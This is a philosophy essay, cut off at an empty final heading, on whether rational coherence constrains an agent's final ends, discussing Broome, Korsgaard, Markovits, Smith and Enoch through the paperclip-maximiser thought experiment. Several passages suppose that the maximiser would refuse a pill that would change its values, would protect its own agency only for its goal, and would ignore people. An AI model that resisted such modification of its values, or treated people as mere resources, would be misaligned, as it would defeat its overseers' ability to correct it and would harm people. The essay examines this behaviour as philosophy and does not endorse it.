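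According to Filipović, Broome counts a difference as a justifier if it makes one outcome better than the other. If it really is cowardly to refuse the mountains, Maurice has a justifier. But suppose he would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly because he had just refused to visit some. Filipović finds it unclear whether this feeling is a justifier and, if it is, why Herb's hatred isn't one too. Perhaps both are, since an unpleasant feeling makes an outcome worse even if its cause is silly. This would excuse Herb if he would really suffer from owning Fiat shares, but not someone with the same preferences who would feel no different. Although the boundary between justifiers and other differences is unclear, Broome's argument requires only that there is one.

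### Letting the agent's concerns decide

A Humean could reply that the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes are different. We count "home" as two outcomes if Maurice minds being a coward and as one if he doesn't, without needing an opinion about whether he *should* mind. James Dreier, who defends moderate Humeanism, observes that we can often excuse a cycle by supposing that the agent has an unusual extra preference. But if the agent doesn't have that preference, the violation is real.

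On this view, transitivity does rule out some preferences, such as those of the coffee drinker who couldn't taste a single lump of sugar. Her preferences among three cups formed a cycle, and presumably she does not care which cups she has turned down. Treating the same cup as a different outcome depending on which cup she turned down would not make her preferences transitive, because she would be indifferent between those outcomes.

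Filipović objects that the reply is still too permissive. Anyone with a settled cycle ranks some option higher against one rival than against another, and usually has some reason to give for it, as Herb certainly does. So the reply shows that transitivity is not empty, but it leaves the moderate Humean unable to criticise Herb. The Humean may not mind much, since she already accepts that people can rationally care about very strange things, and which shares one turned down is just another of them.

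### Options that nobody could offer

Dreier also argues that transitivity still constrains Maurice after we divide his outcomes. Maurice prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying at home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, since turning down mountaineering to stay at home would be cowardly. But he can imagine how he would compare the two if cowardice were not involved. If he would still rather go mountaineering, his preferences are intransitive after all.

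Savage's theory already requires preferences about impossible choices, strange as that may seem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it assumes that an agent has preferences about every way of matching outcomes with states of the world. If one outcome is drinking lemonade in hot weather, the agent must have preferences about an act that leads to this outcome when the weather is cold.

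Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she feels homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Mauricette need not prefer any version of home to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. This shows only that we must apply the test to the distinctions Mauricette draws. She divides "Rome", not "home", so transitivity requires her to prefer Rome without homesickness to staying at home, and she may well do so. Mamou anticipates this answer and complains that agents would have to check a great many imaginary preferences, but a requirement can be genuine even if it is hard to check.

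Herb is a harder case for Dreier because, as Filipović points out, Herb could easily have all the imaginary preferences he needs. The table for Maurice shows that this holds in general. Its utilities rank all six outcomes, including pairs that nobody could offer together, so any set of real preferences can be matched with a coherent set of imaginary ones. Broome therefore says that even a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of *practical* preferences, meaning preferences between options a person could actually choose between.

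Dreier answers that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and whether those preferences are rational depends on the agent's other preferences. This seems right. Two people could make the same choices but differ in their imaginary preferences, so that only one was coherent. Structural rationality concerns attitudes, so it can distinguish between them even though they choose alike.

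### Who describes the options?

Mamou's own reply is that Broome expects decision theory to do a job that belongs to another theory. Anyone who describes a decision implicitly claims to have included everything the agent cares about. Maurice can make this claim for the description with three outcomes or for the one with four, but not for both. He can then use decision theory to check whether his preferences are consistent under the description he has chosen. Decision theory can neither permit nor forbid the choice of description, and Mamou thinks the same is true of moderate Humeanism.

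This is a fair account of how decision theorists work, but the same problem arises for the separate theory of description. That theory must either defer to the agent's concerns, so that Herb does not count as incoherent, or override some of them, and so contain requirements like Broome's. Mamou acknowledges that anti-Humean arguments might still succeed at this earlier stage.

Filipović prefers not to distinguish outcomes by what the agent turned down, so staying at home would be a single outcome whatever else was on offer. Transitivity would then rule out many patterns of preference, but Maurice and the polite guest would count as irrational along with Herb. Filipović therefore proposes that transitivity is not a universal requirement, and that people like Maurice can rationally violate it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises a similar restriction in economics, which allows people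 to care about the goods they receive but not about what they leave for others. People do care about what they leave for others, so the restriction misrepresents their values.

A money pump does not settle how finely to divide outcomes. A trader could charge Maurice to swap the mountains for Rome, and then Rome for home. If the trader then offered him the mountains again, staying at home would become cowardly, and Maurice would pay to leave. Broome says this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. It does not show that Maurice is irrational, because the trader's new offer has changed what Maurice has.

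### Does the maximiser violate a requirement of indifference?

Transitivity rules out some patterns of choice if agents are required to be indifferent between outcomes that differ only in what they turned down. This requirement is content-neutral, and the paperclip maximiser satisfies it because it would value a million paperclips equally whether it had turned down staples or a cure for malaria.

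But the requirement is too strict, because by that standard the polite guest is irrational. To excuse him and still condemn Herb, we have to say something about content, such as that politeness matters and merely having turned down Volkswagen does not. Broome's link between justifiers and goodness would let us go further. We could then condemn Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't mind any pain that will come on a future Tuesday, and also the maximiser. Suppose two worlds differ only in that one has an extra paperclip on a distant planet where nobody will ever find it. If the paperclip doesn't make that world any better, rationality requires indifference between the two, but the maximiser prefers the world with it.

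The conclusion depends entirely on the premise about goodness. Broome's argument shows that coherence can forbid something only if some differences do not matter, but it does not show that a difference in the number of paperclips is one of them, so someone who thought that every paperclip made the world better could accept the whole argument.

Requirements of indifference also do not rule out the worst thing about the paperclip maximiser, which is that it is indifferent between a world with a million paperclips and eight billion people and a world with a million paperclips and no people. To condemn this, we would need a requirement to *prefer* one world to the other. We never need such a requirement to keep transitivity from being empty, because caring about too few things does not create a cycle of preferences.

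### Interpreting a maximiser

If an agent's concerns determine which outcomes are different, we need a way to find out what they are. Some philosophers think we can do this only by assuming the agent is partly sensible. That assumption might limit the content of its ends in another way.

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis imagines that we are trying to discover what a man called Karl believes, desires and means by his words. Elliott emphasises in *Radical Misinterpretation* that we cannot start with any facts about Karl's mind or language. We have to work these out from facts about Karl as a physical system, including how he moves.

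Lewis's principle that we should ascribe beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour rational does not by itself settle which ones to ascribe. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey. He may want to stay dry and believe umbrellas keep off the rain. But his behaviour would make just as much sense if he wanted to get wet and believed umbrellas attract rain. As with Maurice's outcomes, if we can ascribe anything we like, we can make any behaviour look rational. Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity, under which we should ascribe to Karl the beliefs and desires we would have in his place, assuming he shares our basic values and our way of learning from evidence. Donald Davidson similarly held that we can interpret a speaker only if we assume that she is largely rational and that most of her beliefs are true.

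A Humean could use the principle of charity to interpret Maurice's choices. They might show that he dislikes cowardice, or that he dislikes being at home whenever someone has mentioned mountains. Charity supports the first reading, because we can imagine minding cowardice ourselves. The Humean would be relying on a view about what is worth minding, but only to work out what Maurice *does* mind. She would not have to say that the stranger preference was irrational.

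Charity is unlikely to rule out the maximiser, because it applies to an agent's attitudes as a whole and evidence can outweigh charity. Suppose we observe an agent that buys steel and fills warehouses with paperclips. The charitable guess is that it wants to sell them. That guess becomes hard to maintain if the agent never sells any, refuses every offer of money to stop, and melts down its own coins for wire. We can understand such an agent because it is familiar in so many other ways. It has mostly true beliefs about steel, and it takes the means to its end.

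Lewis's assumption of shared values is a greater obstacle than Davidson's assumption of largely true beliefs, because the maximiser shares none of our basic values. But Elliott describes Karl as an ordinary human being with ordinary desires, so we can reasonably assume that Karl shares them. Lewis later wrote, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), that he had stated the problem too individualistically, as if Karl were a unique being. If we can also study others of Karl's kind, we might understand a man with bizarre ends by comparing him with people whose ends are more normal. If a maximiser were the only one of its kind, we would have to rely on its own behaviour and circumstances.

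An agent's behaviour might not settle exactly what it wants. An agent that aims to maximise paperclips for ever may act, for now, just like one that will lose interest in the year 3000. This would not surprise philosophers who think there is never "one unique, correct way" to determine what someone means and believes, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*. But neither end is more sensible than the other, so the uncertainty gives us no reason to think that the agent really wants something better.

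Even if charity ruled out every interpretation on which an agent's only final end was to maximise paperclips, it would follow only that no such agent could exist. A critic of the maximiser set out to show instead that such an agent would be irrational.

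## Does coherence commit every agent to valuing persons?

Coherence requirements apply to an agent whatever its ends are, so they seem unable to rule out the maximiser's ends. Some Kantian philosophers disagree, arguing that it is incoherent to value anything without also valuing persons. Every agent values something, so on this view every coherent agent must value persons, and the maximiser would be incoherent if it regarded people only as a source of iron.

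On this view, we must value "humanity". As Korsgaard (2021) explains in *Valuing Our Humanity*, Kant used the word to mean the capacity to determine one's ends through rational choice, not the human species, so an intelligent alien could have humanity too. Valuing humanity means respecting those who have it, by treating them as ends in themselves and never as mere means. It does not mean trying to produce as much humanity as possible.

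### Korsgaard's regress

Korsgaard attributes the following argument to Kant. We cannot decide to pursue something unless we take it to be good, but most of the things we want are not good in themselves. A game of cards would have no value if nobody cared to play. So we must suppose that we make things good by choosing them, and this attributes a special value to ourselves. Ridge, in *Why Must We Treat Humanity with Respect?*, calls this the regress argument because it traces the value of each thing back to whatever that value depends on, until it reaches our power of rational choice, whose value depends on nothing else. Timmermann (2006), in *Value without regress*, denies that Kant argued this way, but the argument could be sound even if it is only Korsgaard's.

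Korsgaard gives her own version in the lectures *The Sources of Normativity*. An animal, she thinks, simply acts on its desires. A person can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act, and she cannot go on until she has an answer. She finds one in what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as "mother" or "doctor". If a psychiatrist feels like gossiping about a patient, she rejects the desire because psychiatrists don't do that. With some help from a reconstruction in *Valuing humanity*, a paper on Korsgaard's argument, we can set out the regress as follows:

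1. If you value something enough to act for its sake, you take yourself to have a reason to act.
2. You take yourself to have this reason because of some practical identity.
3. A practical identity cannot give you reasons unless you see some value in it.
4. No particular identity is valuable simply as such. Yours is valuable because you need some identity or other if you are to have reasons to live by.
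5. Your having reasons to live by matters only if you matter, as a being who acts on reasons.
6. So you must value your own humanity, as the source of your reasons.
7. Other people have humanity too, so you must value it in everyone.

Korsgaard illustrates steps 4 and 5 with a communitarian, who says that people should think of themselves as members of a particular community, not as abstract individuals. If we ask him why, he answers that human beings need such ties and that life is meaningless without them. He gives this reason on behalf of all human beings rather than as a member of his own community, so he is already treating "human being" as an identity that matters.

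One could accept that our humanity is a condition of all value and still doubt that it is valuable. Printed poems require ink, but someone who loves poetry need not value ink. In her 2021 paper, Korsgaard no longer relies on the general principle that the condition of all value must be valuable. She argues instead that to value a person *is* to treat the objects of that person's interests and choices as worth pursuing. You treat your own interests this way only because they are yours, so you value yourself.

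### From oneself to everyone

Korsgaard herself says that consistency is not enough to establish step 7. Consistency requires me to admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but it doesn't require me to share yours. Two egoists could agree about all of this and still be in conflict.

Korsgaard tries to close the gap by arguing that reasons are public, borrowing an argument about language from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose I give the name "S" to a sensation that I could never describe to anyone else. Nothing could count as using "S" wrongly, since whatever seemed right to me would be right, so "S" would mean nothing. A word has a meaning for me only if I could teach it to you and hold you to it. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons, so that if I can bind myself by a reason, I must be able to bind you by it.

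She also points out that we readily respond to other people's reasons. If I call your name, you either stop or feel that you owe me an excuse. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, and he asks how you would like being treated that way. You realise that you would resent it and would think your tormentor had a reason to stop. If you would give your tormentor that reason just by being *someone*, then the stranger gives you a reason to stop, because he is someone too.

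The argument from language shows at most that other people must be able to understand your reasons. A chess player understands why her opponent wants to capture her queen, but this gives her no reason to let him. The stranger's question is more powerful, but it relies on how you would feel in his place. Korsgaard says you can escape it only by hearing his words as mere noise, but the maximiser could understand every word. If someone tormented it, it would object only if this led to fewer paperclips, and it would not think the tormentor had any other reason to stop. Worsnip points out that you can believe in a moral rule against treating others as you would not want to be treated, and still deny that people who break it are incoherent.

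Korsgaard's later paper offers a better reply. She distinguishes two ways of valuing one's humanity. One is to think of it as a valuable property, like intelligence. Someone could perhaps prize his own intelligence without caring about anyone else's. The other is to think of it as a kind of standing, like citizenship. If I say that I can vote here because I am a citizen, and you reply that you are a citizen too, I can't sensibly answer that only my citizenship counts. Korsgaard thinks that when we treat our ends as good merely because we have chosen them, we claim the standing to make things good. On her view, we claim it because of a capacity that other people share, so we must respect their choices as well.

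This argument is hard to resist for anyone who claims the right to make things good for *everyone*, but the comparison assumes that we all belong to one electorate. If each agent's choices settle only what that agent has reason to do, we are more like citizens of different countries. I can recognise that you have the same right to settle your reasons as I have to settle mine, without accepting that your choices give me reasons.

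### Markovits's chain

Julia Markovits, in her book *Moral Reason* (2014), tries to reach a similar conclusion by starting from ordinary means and ends. Her principle is that anyone who values a means must, to be coherent, also value the "more fundamental end" that it serves. She applies it to someone who values flossing her teeth, in a chain that Worsnip sets out like this:

1. It is incoherent to value flossing regularly and not value good dental health.
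2. It is incoherent to value good dental health and not value avoiding pain (or living longer).
3. It is incoherent to value avoiding pain and not value oneself.
4. It is incoherent to value oneself and not value humanity.

Anyone who values flossing but not humanity must break the chain somewhere, and so is incoherent. The same is supposed to be true whatever end we start with.

Worsnip also explains how this could make all immorality incoherent. Suppose that every immoral action frustrates the end of humanity, and that it is incoherent to frustrate one's own ends intentionally. If someone who acts immorally has humanity as an end, she is frustrating her own end. If she lacks it, the chain of argument implies that she is incoherent. The argument has a gap, because she may not realise that her action frustrates the end, but this doesn't exempt the maximiser, which knows what it is doing to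 people.

Worsnip's main objection is that the chain violates a constraint on judgements of incoherence, which must not depend on whether there are good reasons for the attitudes involved or on what would count as a good reason for them. The verdict on Ravi's beliefs about taxes satisfies this constraint, since people with opposite views about taxes can agree on that verdict. By contrast, valuing flossing but not dental health seems odd only because we cannot think of any other good reason to floss. Someone who valued flossing for its own sake would probably be mistaken about what is worth valuing, but her attitudes would not be incoherent.

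The later links have the same weakness. A vain man may want good teeth for the sake of his smile. Someone who wants to avoid pain may think pain is bad wherever it occurs, without thinking that he is especially valuable. An egoist values himself and nobody else. Whether these people are making a mistake depends on what is worth caring about, which is a question about reasons.

It would be incoherent to value flossing as a means to dental health and not value dental health at all. But if we revise Markovits's principle so that the "more fundamental end" is the one the agent herself has in view, tracing her means back to their ends leads only to whatever she values for its own sake. For some people that may be humanity, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

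A Kantian might reply that the constraint is too strict. John Broome argued that we cannot apply even transitivity until we decide which differences between outcomes it is rational to care about. If he is right, judgements of incoherence sometimes depend on substantive ones, and perhaps Markovits's can too. But she thinks that our reasons depend on the ends we would have if we were coherent, and she wants coherence to be an "Archimedean point" from which we can settle disputes about reasons with people who reject morality. Coherence cannot play this role if we have to settle those disputes before we can say who is incoherent.

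### Must there be one source of value?

Markovits also has an argument, summarised in Ebels-Duggan's review of *Moral Reason*, that does not depend on the details of the chain. You take your ends to matter, and you should prefer a single explanation of why they matter to a long list of unrelated ones. Happiness cannot be the explanation, because people reasonably sacrifice it for other things, as when a physicist gives up her wellbeing for knowledge. The best explanation is that they matter because *you* matter. Other people matter in the same way, so their ends matter too.

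This argument also uses premises that a moral sceptic could reject. To dismiss happiness, Markovits presumes that everyone is equally good at choosing worthwhile ends. Ebels-Duggan doubts this and thinks any determined sceptic would resist it, since it is arguably as contestable as the moral conclusion and uncomfortably similar to it. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, adds that "incoherent" can mean either "inconsistent" or "not properly systematic". A person with a jumble of unrelated ends may be incoherent in the second sense, but she does not contradict herself.

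Markovits considers a case very like the maximiser's, in which someone cares only about collecting stamps. His ends form a perfect system, but she objects that he lacks humility, because he dismisses almost everyone else's view of what is valuable and cannot defend the dismissal.

Sobel agrees that this would be a good objection to a collector who thought that only *his* own values gave everyone reasons to promote them. But the collector could hold that his values give him reasons and yours give you reasons, which is a unified explanation that treats everyone alike. Markovits "suspects" that we can recognise reasons of this kind only if we see some value behind them that counts for everyone. For example, she thinks we can recognise that you have a special reason to help your child only if we think it is good that people in general help their children. Sobel does not claim that she is wrong,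 but he argues that a suspicion is not enough to show that people who disagree are incoherent, and this seems right.

### Running the arguments on the maximiser

For the maximiser, Markovits's chain stops at paperclips. The maximiser values steel as a means to paperclips, so coherence requires it to value paperclips too. It does, but not as a means to anything else, so there is no more fundamental end to which the chain could lead.

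Korsgaard can answer that her own regress doesn't stop there. As Langton (2007) recounts, she distinguishes valuing a thing for its own sake from thinking that it has its value *in itself*. A man may treasure his grandmother's ring for its own sake, with no thought of using or selling it, and still think that it is valuable only because she wore it. So even if the maximiser wants paperclips for their own sake, we can ask it what makes them valuable. It could respond in three ways:

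1. It might never consider the question. Its desires would then move it directly, as Korsgaard thinks an animal's do, and the regress would not begin.
2. It might answer that paperclips are valuable in themselves. This is a form of realism about value, and it stops the regress at paperclips.
3. It might answer that they are valuable because it has chosen them. Only this answer leads back to the maximiser itself.

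Korsgaard argues against realism by asking why we should believe in intrinsically valuable things. She thinks realists posit them only because they are already confident of what is valuable. But an agent unmoved by her arguments is at worst mistaken about the nature of value. Many philosophers are realists, and we don't call them incoherent.

The second answer also fits the maximiser better than the third. Suppose we offered it a pill that would make it stop caring about paperclips. The maximiser would refuse, because taking the pill would lead to fewer paperclips, and it wants more of them whether or not it will still care about them. If it thought paperclips were valuable only because it chose them, it could expect them to stop mattering once it took the pill, and need not regret the change.

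For the same reason, the maximiser seems to value its own agency instrumentally. It protects its power to make choices because that power produces paperclips. If it could make one more paperclip in total by melting itself down, it would do so. Korsgaard could say that it must value its agency as the source of its reasons and not as a tool. But it has to accept this only if it thinks that its agency *is* the source of its reasons, as it does on the third answer. Her later argument has the same limitation, because it applies to people who pursue things just because they are in their own interests, and the maximiser does not make paperclips because they are good for *it*.

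Suppose a paperclip-maximizing agent does value its own power of choice for its own sake. It could still say that its choices make paperclips valuable for it, and that ours make other things valuable for us. It would then have to admit that we have reasons to stop it, but not that it has a reason to stop. Allan Gibbard raised a similar worry about Korsgaard's view. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* illustrates this worry with an ideally coherent Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun.

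A less stubborn maximiser might believe that rational choice makes things good for everyone and that human beings choose rationally. It could not then coherently treat human choices as worthless. But the conflict would be between its actions and its own theory of value, so it could resolve the conflict by changing the theory instead of its actions.

### Starting from what an agent is

The arguments so far start from something an agent values, but another approach starts from what it is to be an agent. According to Wallace and Kiesewetter, Kantian constructivists think the principles of practical reason bind us because they are constitutive of rational agency, meaning that we commit ourselves to them by being rational agents. Philosophers call such views constitutivist. Markovits and Walden (2018) note that some constructivists take one kind of normative fact for granted and use it to explain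 another, while more ambitious ones try to construct all normative facts from non-normative materials.

Michael Smith's project is of the ambitious kind. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for being a good one. A toaster is for making toast, so a good toaster makes it well. An agent is something that forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to satisfy its desires. An ideal agent therefore has, and fully exercises, the capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy its desires in it.
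2. Desires can get in the way of these capacities. If someone wants to believe that she is healthy whatever the evidence, she can satisfy the desire only by damaging her ability to know the truth. To be reliably ideal, an agent must therefore have a strong desire not to interfere with the exercise of her own capacities.
3. Agents depend on themselves over time. Someone working through a long proof relies on having done the earlier steps properly, and on still being able to think when she reaches the later ones. So an ideal agent also wants not to interfere with her future self, and wants to help make sure that her future self has the capacities she will need.
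4. It would be arbitrary to care in this way only about her own capacities, since she depends on other agents too. So an ideal agent wants to help *all* agents to have these capacities, and not to interfere when they use them.
5. What we have reason to do depends on what we would want if we were ideal agents. So we all have reason to help others and not to interfere with them.

The maximiser interferes with other agents on an enormous scale, so if Smith is right, it is far from ideal and has strong reasons to stop. Unlike Markovits's chain, his argument does not begin with a claim about which ends are worth having. It also explains why the maximiser has good reason to look after its own capacities, which the maximiser would mostly accept, since an agent with false beliefs and no ability to plan would make very few paperclips.

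However, the maximiser would look after its capacities only as long as they were useful. Suppose someone offered it a billion paperclips to believe a harmless falsehood. The maximiser would accept, whereas Smith's ideal agent would presumably refuse, because its desire to protect its capacities does not depend on its other ends. Smith could say that the maximiser is a worse agent for accepting, but accepting satisfies its desires better, and satisfying desires was half of what made an agent ideal.

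The fourth step is the most doubtful. The maximiser has an obvious reason to treat its future self differently from other agents, because its future self will make paperclips and most of them will not. Someone with ordinary ends can draw the distinction too. Sobel argues that it is not arbitrary to say that a person's reasons depend on what she will value later as well as on what she values now, because she lasts through time. This argument does not extend to strangers, since they are not later stages of her. Sobel also doubts that Kantians who rely on ideas of unity and system, among whom he includes Smith, have shown that their idealised agent still captures the real agent's own point of view.

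### The shmagency objection

David Enoch raises an objection to every argument of this kind. Suppose that an agent, by definition, aims at whatever the constitutivist says agents aim at. Enoch imagines someone who replies that he doesn't care whether he counts as an agent. He is happy to be a "shmagent", a being that lacks the constitutive features of agency but is otherwise as much like an agent as possible (as defined in Paakkunainen 2018, *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*). Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to win may not be playing chess, but this matters only if he has some reason to play. Enoch concludes that the nature of agency cannot give anyone reasons unless there is already a reason to be an agent, and that constitutivists have not explained where that reason comes from.

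Constitutivists usually reply that agency, unlike chess, is not something we can opt out of. Anyone who asks "why should I be an agent?" is looking for a reason, which only agents do, so they cannot ask the question from outside agency. Enoch answers that a game can be inescapable even if we have no reason to play it well. If kidnappers forced me to play chess for the rest of my life, that alone would not give me a reason to try to win.

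*The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that the objection is much weaker than it seems, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's norms comes from. Paakkunainen argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. This is plausible, because people can acquire reasons from a position they had no reason to take up. A man who had no reason to become a father still has reasons to look after his child.

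Even if we set the shmagency objection aside, constitutivists have to show that the maximiser is an agent in the sense their argument needs. If an agent is just something that has beliefs and ends and takes the means to those ends, the maximiser is one, and it could not pursue paperclips without being one. Nothing about persons seems to follow from this definition, though. Much more might follow if an agent must also regard its own power of choice as the source of all value. But the maximiser could build factories, learn physics and answer our questions without regarding its power of choice that way, so it could opt out of this richer kind of agency without changing what it does.

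Korsgaard might say that a being like this does not really act, since she thinks a reflective being cannot act without valuing its own humanity. In that case the maximiser's failing would be that it is not a full agent, rather than that its attitudes clash.

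## Must an agent with conflicting final ends revise them?

The paperclip maximiser has only one final end, but most people have several, and these often conflict. A teacher might care about her children, her pupils and her piano playing, and not have time for all three. If coherence required her to revise her ends until they no longer conflicted, it would constrain ends after all, at least for agents with more than one.

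Whether coherence requires an agent to revise conflicting ends depends on the kind of conflict. Some ends compete for time or materials, so an agent cannot fully achieve both. Others are hard to rank, as when someone cannot say how much pleasure would make up for a given loss of health. And sometimes an agent could achieve both ends, but its reason for pursuing each counts against pursuing the other. For example, a landowner with plenty of land might want to leave one field wild because he thinks people should never interfere with nature, and to lay out a formal garden in another because he thinks land is wasted until someone shapes it.

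### Ends that compete

Suppose an agent wants both paperclips and staples for their own sake but has only enough wire for 100 items. Its utility is 3√c + 4√s, where c is the number of paperclips and s the number of staples. The weights 3 and 4 reflect how much it cares about each, and the square roots mean that each extra paperclip or staple matters less than the last one of its kind.

| Paperclips | Staples | Utility |
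|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| 0 | 100 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| 50 | 50 | about 49.5 |
| 36 | 64 | (3 × 6) + (4 × 8) = 50 |

The best division is 36 paperclips and 64 staples. If the agent had wire for only 25 items, the best division would be 9 paperclips and 16 staples. It would make fewer of each, but its weights would stay the same, and it would still want as many of both as it could get.

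This agent would be incoherent if it intended to make 100 paperclips and 100 staples while knowing that it can't do both. But it can drop that plan without dropping either end. The axioms of decision theory don't require it to choose between the two ends either, since a single utility function can represent preferences that reflect many ends.

But coherence doesn't settle what the weights should be. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives the example of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and accepting an offer from Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two jobs on ten objectives. Petersen imagines a simpler version with three objectives.

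| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Both sets of weights are coherent. After doing their calculation, the real Raiffas committed themselves in every way except formally and waited a week to see how they slept.

### Ends that an agent cannot rank

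The Raiffas' method assumes they can say how much culture would make up for a given loss of research. If they can't, they may have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Even if completeness requires them to close the gap, they can go on caring about both culture and research.

Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, argue that it can be reasonable not to make up one's mind. They define a person as ambivalent if she both wants something to happen and wants it not to happen, and does not judge either outcome better. For example, someone wondering whether to have a child may want a family, want to keep her freedom, and have no view about which would be better. A recovering addict who craves a drug is not ambivalent if he thinks it best to abstain.

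Feldman and Hazlett think her conflicting desires can both be fitting, because goodness differs from truth. A proposition and its negation cannot both be true, so contradictory beliefs cannot both be correct. But having a child may be good in some ways, and not having one may be good in others. If she had only one of the two desires, she would be insensitive to something that matters.

They describe four situations in which it is reasonable to leave such a conflict unresolved:

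1. The options seem equally good.
2. The values at stake seem impossible to compare, so that there is no fact about which option is better.
3. One option may be better, but the situation is too complicated for the person to tell which.
4. The choice would change what she values, so she has no stable standard by which to judge it.

Feldman and Hazlett disagree with Harry Frankfurt, who thinks it is better to be wholehearted, which involves deciding which of one's conflicting desires one really stands behind. They reply that taking sides may not end the conflict. If the woman dismisses her wish for a child as something her parents foisted on her, she may still have the wish and now also feel alienated from it. If she does get rid of it, she may betray something she cares about.

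This is a good defence of conflicting *desires*, but it does not extend to intentions. If she intends to have a child and also intends not to, she is incoherent and has to give up at least one intention, though she can keep both desires. Feldman and Hazlett allow that an ambivalent person may act on a coin toss and remain ambivalent.

### Ends whose justifications clash

The landowner is under more pressure to revise his ends. He believes that people should never interfere with nature and that land is wasted until someone shapes it. If he also believes that we should not waste land, his beliefs about what he ought to do with his fields are inconsistent. Suppose he gives up only the belief that unshaped land is wasted. He then believes that he ought not to lay out the garden, so if he still intends to, he violates the enkratic requirement.

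But he could just as coherently have kept the other belief and ploughed up the wild field. He could also qualify both beliefs, perhaps deciding to leave untouched land alone and shape only land that people have already farmed. Which he should do depends on what is true about nature and waste. He faces pressure to revise his ends only because he justifies them with general beliefs. An agent that wanted a wild field and a garden for no further reason would have no justifications to reconcile.

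### Making ends more specific

In these examples, an agent's ends are already definite before it deliberates. Aurel Kolnai (1962) and David Wiggins (1975) argued that much of our deliberation is about what our ends are. We often start with an end that is too vague to act on and work out what would count as achieving it. Aristotle had already remarked that calling happiness the chief good is a platitude, and that we need a clearer account of what happiness is.

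Making an end more specific can resolve a conflict. A teacher may want to be a good mother and a good pianist, and find that each seems to need every evening. If she decides that being a good mother means being home for dinner and bedtime, she can practise afterwards and keep both ends.

Petersen's example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who stops hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We could say that Scrooge acquired a new final end, or that he always wanted to be happy and discovered a better way. If happiness is a vague enough end, there may be no sharp line between finding a means to it and finding out what it is.

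In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson holds that we can adjust several final ends to one another, and that none of them has to stay fixed. He thinks we do not need one supreme end to act as what he calls an "umpire". We can revise beliefs in a similar way. Someone who sees a tiny flying elephant may distrust her eyes or change her mind about elephants, depending on what else she believes.

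Specification seems to describe well how people deliberate. But a vague end usually allows many specifications, and the most coherent one need not be the best. Before Christmas Eve, Scrooge could have decided that his happiness consisted in hoarding money and arranged the rest of his life around it.

### Scoring the coherence of goals

Elijah Millgram and Paul Thagard built a computational model of the mutual adjustment of ends. *Deliberative coherence* (Millgram and Thagard 1996) describes a program that chooses between plans by how well their parts fit together. *Inference to the best plan* (Thagard and Millgram 1997) emphasises that a decision-maker evaluates goals as well as actions, and may adopt a goal, reject it or change its importance.

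A small example, which uses a scoring rule that Thagard later formalised with Karsten Verbeurgt, shows how this differs from fixed weights. A pianist has two goals, to perform in Vienna and to live near her parents. She can move or stay. The score is the sum of the following points:

1. Moving supports performing. This earns 4 points if she accepts both or rejects both.
2. Staying supports living near her parents. This also earns 4 points if she accepts both or rejects both.
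3. She cannot both move and stay. This earns 4 points if she accepts exactly one of them.
4. Performing has an initial priority of 2 and living near her parents a priority of 3. She earns these points for each goal she keeps.

| What she accepts | Score |
|---|---|
| Staying, and living near her parents | 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 |
| Moving, and performing | 4 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 14 |
| Staying, and both goals | 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 |
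| Moving, and both goals | 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 |

The best-scoring combination is to stay and give up the goal of performing. An agent with fixed weights might also stay, but she would still wish she could perform. In the coherence model, that wish counts against her because it does not fit her plan.

Giving up an ambition like this is sometimes sensible. But the pianist may be like the fox in the fable, who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because it adjusts desires to fit the facts. Way's rules about basing would forbid it. A high score for coherence therefore doesn't show that the revision was reasonable.

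The scoring is also content-neutral, so with the same numbers an agent could give up curing malaria to make paperclips.

### Is a more unified set of desires more rational?

Michael Smith's account of ideal agency gave all agents a desire to help one another. His earlier book, *The Moral Problem* (1994), suggests more generally that a set of desires is more rational if it is more coherent and unified. We can often unify our desires by adding a general one that explains and justifies the rest, much as a scientific theory unifies separate observations. A woman who wants to help her sister, her neighbour and a stranded motorist might come to want to help people in general. If she then noticed that she was indifferent to foreigners, she would have some reason to change that.

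Her desires improve because most of them were good to begin with. Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula could also unify his desires, by adopting a general aim of causing suffering and suppressing his remaining affection for his friends. An agent that wanted paperclips above all, and had a faint wish to be fair, could become more unified by dropping that wish. The maximiser has only one end, so it has nothing to unify. Since agents with very different starting points can each become unified, unity alone gives us no reason to expect fully rational agents to converge on the same desires, as Smith hoped they would.

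### Petersen's argument

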